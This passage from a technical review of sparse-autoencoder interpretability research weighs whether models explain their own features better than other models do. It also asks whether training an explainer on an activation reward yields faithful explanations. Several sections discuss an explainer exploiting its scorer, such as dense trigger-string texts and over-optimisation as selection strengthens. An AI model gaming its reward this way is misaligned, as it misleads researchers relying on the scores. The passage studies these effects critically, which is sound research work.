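*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives a better estimate of what translation can achieve with plenty of data, although it concerns questions about the text behind whole activations instead of SAE features. Its adapters turn one model's activation into a series of vectors that another model can read like tokens. Training used about 470,000 examples to align the two models and 950,000 question-answer pairs. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the BERTScore was 0.379 for Llama itself, 0.369 for Qwen3-4B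 and 0.388 for Qwen3-14B. The differences are small, but a larger, unrelated model with a good adapter did at least as well as the target model.

Much of the skill also carried over between target models. A Qwen3-4B that had learned to explain its own activations still scored 0.346 on Llama's activations after the researchers froze it and trained only a new adapter.

### Predicting behaviour without a vector

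Matching vector spaces can't account for every advantage models have in explaining themselves. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, which involves no vectors, the explainer reads a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and predicts how the target model's answer would change without the hint. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

| Target model | Qwen3-8B as explainer | Llama-3.1-8B as explainer |
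|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model predicts itself best, so the result can't simply be due to one being a better explainer. The average self-advantage is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Q(A,A) - Q(B,A) + Q(B,B) - Q(A,B)\big],$$

which here is 16 points. In a third task, the explainer predicts what happens when researchers replace some of the target model's activations. The average self-advantage is about eight points. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activation, Qwen still predicted its own outcomes correctly 59.9% of the time, while Llama managed 54.1% with the activation. Much of Qwen's advantage on this task therefore comes from something other than reading the vector.

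*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage with ordinary text explanations. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from different model families did, even when those came from stronger models. Some models might have benefited from access to their own reasoning traces, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

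A model can gain this advantage simply by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation and accept it as a form of privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal states. It also doesn't obviously help a model describe an SAE feature, because stating a feature's meaning isn't part of any task the model ordinarily does.

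Evidence that untrained models can notice changes to their own activations is also weaker than it first appears. Models can sometimes report that researchers have injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials where the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than the injection itself. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible on some tasks, but not universal or reliable.

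For SAE features, the results favour the weaker claim. Models closely related to the target explain its features as well as the target does, or better. Alignment removes most of the large model's deficit in label similarity, and the gap between Llama and Qwen shrinks with more data. The 4B Gemma's lead and the remaining gaps on full activations could reflect privileged access, but imperfect translation could also explain both.

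### Two experiments that would separate the claims

With little compute, researchers could test whether Llama's advantage over Qwen comes from the feature vectors already matching Llama's space. They would multiply all the vectors by the same random rotation matrix before giving them to Llama. The rotation preserves every length and angle, so no information is lost, but the vectors no longer match Llama's space. Llama would then have to learn a projection from a random start, as Qwen did. If Llama's label similarity fell from 76 to about 70, matching spaces would be enough to explain Qwen's lower score. If it stayed near 76, the gap would need another explanation, such as the lack of an exact linear translation between the two models. Another run with randomly shuffled labels would show how much similarity comes from writing typical labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also uses this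 control.

Testing privileged access itself requires two models that share the same features but use them differently. Researchers could copy a model and fine-tune only the layers after the SAE, so that some features have new effects. For example, a feature for coffee might make legal vocabulary more likely in the copy. Because the earlier layers would be identical, the same texts would activate the same features equally strongly in both models.

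Both models would then explain the altered features from the same vectors, injected at the SAE's layer. Pepper and colleagues' adapters would suit this test because they leave the explainer frozen, so training couldn't erase the new effects. The adapters would learn from descriptions of what unaltered features do to the output, since labels based on activating texts would be the same for both models. Researchers would score each explanation against the feature's measured effect in each model and calculate $\Delta$. If both models wrote the same explanations, $\Delta$ would be exactly zero. If each described its own effects better, $\Delta$ would be positive. A mismatch between vector spaces at the point of injection couldn't cause that result.

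Even a positive result could be trivial, because injecting the coffee feature into the copy would make legal words more likely in anything it writes, including the explanation. Some of the new effects should therefore change the form of the text instead of its vocabulary, for example by making the copy write in capitals. An explanation that mentions capital letters would then describe the effect, while one that is about coffee but written in capitals would only reproduce it.

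## Whether training on a score makes explanations more faithful

The case for training an explainer on a score is the same whichever model does the explaining. He and colleagues start from the intuition that texts written from a faithful explanation should reliably activate the feature. If they keep failing, the explanation must be too broad, incomplete or invented. Getting from there to the claim that training on activations makes explanations more faithful takes four premises:

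1. The score tracks faithfulness, so a higher-scoring explanation matches the feature better.
2. Training raises the score by improving descriptions and not by exploiting the scorer.
3. The gain also appears on measures unlike the reward.
4. People who read the new explanations understand the features better.

SAEExplainer is a good test case because He and colleagues published results that bear on all four.

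### Does a higher score mean a more faithful explanation?

If texts written from an explanation never activate the feature, something is wrong with the explanation. But an explanation may still be incomplete even if all the texts written from it activate the feature. For example, "'stop' after 'don't'" is incomplete if the feature also activates on "stop" after "won't".

SAEExplainer's reward also doesn't require the texts to activate the feature reliably, because one strong activation among the four is enough for a high score. The table shows how quickly the chance of at least one success rises.

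| Share of texts that activate the feature | Chance that at least one of four does |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 99.8% |

The maximum distinguishes explanations that almost never work from those that sometimes do, but it shows little of the difference between a 30% hit rate and a 100% hit rate.

This flaw did limited damage. Generative accuracy, which does count how many texts succeed, still rose sharply in the first round of preference training. Most of the warmed-up explainer's candidates probably ranged from useless to partly right, and the maximum is informative in that range. It becomes less informative as the explainer improves, so rewarding the share of texts that succeed would help most in later rounds.

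The reward also includes no texts that should leave the feature inactive. Such texts can expose omissions if they are close to what the explanation describes. For example, a generator asked for near misses of "'stop' after 'don't'" might write "They won't stop", and if the feature activated, the explanation would be too narrow. Ma and colleagues' close negatives expose explanations that are too broad. Unrelated texts can reveal only that a feature is active on almost everything, and He and colleagues' filter already removes some of those features because all six candidates would score about the same.

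Experiments on untrained networks raise a more general doubt about automated scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In a control condition, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which removed the link between words and vectors. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and performed the fuzzing test.

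In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores of trained and random networks differed more in small models. The overlap doesn't necessarily make the scores worthless, because many of the explanations of random networks may have been correct. A random network still starts from the same vector each time it processes a given token, so an SAE can find features that respond to one token. If a feature responds only to "river", then "the word 'river'" is an accurate explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, activation was concentrated on one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

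The experiment therefore shows that a feature can have an accurate, high-scoring explanation even if the network has learned nothing, not that false explanations get high scores. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones. A trained explainer's high average score may come from features that respond to single words, which are easy to describe. Separate results for token-specific and abstract features would show whether training helps with both, but He and colleagues don't report them.

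*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. One version kept every decoder direction random, which would make it a demanding control for explainers that read those directions.

Expert judgements give more direct evidence that bad explanations can score well. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the layers on which He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer. Three interpretability researchers each assigned a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. For comparison, Kim and colleagues applied a rule based only on automated measures, including fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Among features whose activating texts had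 no coherent pattern, the rule classified 58% as well explained.

The rule was lenient, with a cut-off at an average score of 0.35, which Kim and colleagues had chosen as a first screen for human reviewers. A stricter cut-off would approve fewer of these features. One of the paper's authors supplied the reference labels and consulted a language model's reasoning. But a generative test could have the same weakness, since a feature with no overall pattern may still respond strongly to a phrase that the explanation happens to name.

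### Better descriptions or better trigger strings

Feature 1943 of the same SAE shows how hard it can be to distinguish a better description from one that exploits the scorer. Neuronpedia's default label mentions coding syntax and web development. A text written from that label, about an HTML button, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's explanation names the programming language Dart and lists five strings found in Dart code: "dart:core", "package:flutter/foundation.dart", "Zone", "async" and "Future". The text written from this explanation contains all five in a sentence of about 20 words and produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6.

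He et al. treat activations above the recorded maximum as proof that the explainer has improved itself. But if each string contributes to the activation, an unnaturally dense sentence containing all of them could also activate the feature more than ordinary text does. The explanation would then earn a high reward for supplying the strings, whether or not "Dart" summarizes them correctly.

Still, the Dart explanation is clearly better than the web development one, and listing strings is legitimate if the feature responds to them. To find out which part of the explanation matters, it would help to test two more texts, one about Dart that avoids the listed strings and one in Rust, another programming language, that uses "async" and "Future". If only the Dart text activated the feature, the strings would be incidental, but if only the Rust text did, the explanation should name the strings and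 leave out Dart.

In He and colleagues' other example, GPT-5 labelled a Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that label produced no activation. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles reached an activation of 12.4, more than four times the recorded maximum of 2.97. This exposes a weakness in generative accuracy, whose threshold depends on the recorded maximum. Here the threshold would be about 1.5, an eighth of the activation the feature can reach, so even weak activations would count.

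Certain tokens can activate a feature even when the concept they usually accompany is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These figures are on the high side because they come from the most effective of several insertion methods. For the remaining features that they analysed, a language model wrote other counterexamples, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine.

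Their theoretical analysis suggests that such features arise because an SAE's sparsity penalty favours a cue that always takes the same form, such as the word "wait", over a concept whose expression varies across many directions.

These results support both sides of the argument about reward exploitation. The activation reward can't distinguish text that expresses a concept from text that only repeats the right strings. But if a feature responds to the string "wait", an explanation that lists that string is correct and "reasoning" is wrong. A trained explainer's tendency to list exact strings may therefore make many explanations more faithful, even if they look less insightful.

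The experiment with different numbers of candidates is a more systematic test for exploitation. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues built preference pairs from two, six or ten candidates per feature. More candidates mean stronger selection for the reward. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of six 1.27, and the best of ten 1.54. With each increase in candidates, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell, while the input score stayed fairly stable. The discriminative gap was largest with six candidates.

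Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, in which a measure close to the reward improves while a more distant one declines. He and colleagues describe a trade-off between maximum activation and "broad semantic fidelity". However, stronger selection of winners may not be the only cause, because the number of candidates also affects the loser. The loser is the best candidate that scores at least 15% below the winner, and with more candidates its score is usually closer to that margin. The experiment also covers only one layer, and the output score can vary by a few points between training runs.

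Both rounds of preference training raised the output score at layer 15 of Llama. If these findings hold more generally, moderate selection makes explanations more informative about a feature's effect, and stronger selection reverses part of that improvement.

### How far the gain carries over

Generative accuracy, He and colleagues' main measure, closely resembles the reward because both depend on how strongly texts written from the explanation activate the feature. The evaluation uses unseen features and a different prompt, which guards against memorised features and dependence on one prompt. It also measures the share of texts that succeed instead of scoring only the best one. But a high score can't show that an explanation covers everything the feature responds to, because every text is written from the explanation.

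The input score and the discriminative gap also use texts that should not activate the feature, but the generator is prompted to write sentences completely unrelated to the explanation, so it would never write "They won't stop" to test the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'". In the same prompt, the generator is told to include the explanation's words in the activating sentences, which helps any explanation that lists trigger strings.

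The output score is much less like the reward, because it tests what the target model writes when experimenters force the feature to be active. At layer 15 of Llama, SAEExplainer closed 37% of the gap between the default labels' score and 100% on both generative accuracy and the input score, but only 22% on the output score. Its lead on the output score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.7 points.

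Some of the improvement therefore carries over to a measure not used in training. But the judge is instructed to look for the explanation's literal words as well as its themes. An explanation with many specific words has more chances to match the right set of texts, and words that match nothing lower its score only slightly.

### Explanations that fit many features

A faithful explanation should also help distinguish its feature from others. He and colleagues tested this on 2,000 unseen features from layer 15 of Llama, using the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate. This rate takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions, about 200,000 pairs here, and measures the share that get similar explanations. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's labels and 3.7% for SAEExplainer, so the number of these pairs with similar explanations fell from roughly 32,000 with the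 default labels to 7,500 with SAEExplainer.

For example, the default labels describe one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and a dissimilar feature as technical terms related to databases and software development. SAEExplainer describes the first as HTML and CSS elements, and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

The reward never compares one feature with another, so this improvement also goes beyond what training directly rewarded, though a distinctive explanation can still be false. SAEExplainer has an advantage on this test because it reads the same vectors that determine which pairs count as dissimilar, while the writers of the other labels saw only texts. The warmed-up explainer reads those vectors too, so its collision rate would show how much of the improvement came from activation feedback, but He and colleagues don't report it.

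The default labels' 15.9% is puzzling because it is well above the 10% expected by chance. Some of the least similar pairs of directions may have similarly worded labels because they point in partly opposite directions but share a topic, as the reversed directions in Meng and colleagues' experiment often did.

Very different features are also easier to tell apart than similar ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand, in about three words each. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features across 18 layers.

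McCann expresses the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one of $N$ features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, the information that the labels provide is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

Identifying one of these 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65. A reader who knows only the label is left with 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

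These figures overstate the ambiguity within a single SAE, because readers normally know which model and layer a feature comes from. The sample also covers an unusually narrow subject, since the most common labels nearly all concern singular and plural forms. But the experts' notes show that features with identical labels could still behave differently. For example, some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in several languages.

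Detection scores don't penalise giving different features the same explanation. McCann proves that if two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test texts, any detection-style score must be the same for both. The activation reward has a similar problem. If texts containing plural nouns strongly activate all 101 features, "plural nouns" can earn a high reward for each.

McCann argues that optimising for detection scores encourages such generic labels. The activation reward probably encourages more specific ones, at least when a feature depends on context. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, texts written from that specific description will activate it more often than texts written from a generic one. The lower collision rate reported by He and colleagues fits this explanation.

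McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from similar ones. The procedure finds the features most often active on the same texts as the target feature. For each of these neighbours, a judge reads the explanation and two texts, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The judge should rate the first text as the better match. If the "don't stop" feature had a neighbour that responded to "bus stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would give the judge no basis for choosing. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would let the judge pick the right text every time.

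Kim and colleagues found a real pair of features that calls for such a test. One feature is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state". A second feature is active only on "state". Each feature's explanation looks accurate by itself, and a reader can notice the missing exception for "state" only by comparing the two.

Discrimination scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each takes about 32 times as much compute as detection scoring. McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A trained explainer could easily exploit this score, because adding any detail, true or false, can make a label unique.

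### What people can do with the explanations

People may not be able to use a high-scoring explanation. To test this, He et al. gave three annotators anonymised explanations of 50 features, each with two texts. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other had a similar meaning but did not activate it. The annotators had to choose the activating text.

| Source of the explanations | Average correct out of 50 | Share correct |
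|---|---|---|
| Default labels | 31.0 | 62% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.7 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.3 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.7 | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 | 87% |

Guessing would give 25 correct answers. If the annotators guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about 24% of features with the default labels, 63% with Claude's and 75% with SAEExplainer's.

This is He and colleagues' best evidence that training made the explanations more faithful. People made the choices, and the inactive texts were hard negatives, which neither the reward nor the input score uses. The lead over the default labels is much too large to be due to chance. The lead over Claude's labels could be due to chance. It is nine correct answers out of 150, or about 1.4 standard errors if every judgement was independent.

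However, an annotator can choose correctly without much understanding, for example by matching "dart:core" in an explanation with "dart:core" in a text without knowing what Dart is. The activating texts were also strongly activating ones, which are the most likely to contain the listed strings. A harder test would include weakly activating texts and ask people to predict a feature's effect on the model's output.

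Explanations can also influence how people interpret the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert read a summary of several machine-written explanations before looking at the activating texts. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations. After noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", the expert accepted them. This expert reversed three decisions in this way. Kim and colleagues saw no such effect with the other two experts, who examined the texts first. The test by He and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because recorded activations determine the correct answer.

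### Features with several meanings

Some features may have no short, faithful explanation that a model could be trained to give. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample of test texts may contain neither. If so, an explanation that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score from a judge that always predicts "inactive".

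The incomplete explanation would also earn a full activation reward, since every text about Socrates activates the feature. A test with five texts about Socrates, five about Los Angeles and ten about other subjects would reveal the omission. The explanation would have a balanced accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.58 with the true activations. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would score perfectly on both measures, but adding the second subject would not increase the explainer's activation reward.

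If a feature has two meanings, a short explanation can name both, but if it has many unrelated triggers, a complete explanation becomes a long list. A general term that covers all the triggers usually covers many other things too.

Zhang and Wang looked for hidden multiple meanings in the features of more than 600 SAEs. They ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of its SAE's total activation. A judge then used each feature's explanation to order three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The judge got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The difference is small, but it appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang interpret it as a sign that dominant features more often mix meanings, though a feature with one meaning that is hard to put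 into words could also score low.

The results from Kim and colleagues' experts suggest that many features have no coherent pattern to explain. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, they classified 45% to 51% of features as well explained and 43% to 46% as active on texts with no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough because they depend mostly on the classifier, which often disagreed with the reference labels. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several distinct meanings may need a separate category. Even so, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy of 54.5% at this layer may be closer to the limit for short explanations than it appears.

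For a feature with no coherent pattern, the faithful answer is that no clear description exists. The activation reward can't favour this answer, because a generator can't use it to write activating texts. He et al. exclude features that no candidate activates strongly, so the explainer doesn't learn wrong answers from them. But it also gets no examples to learn when it should decline to describe a feature.
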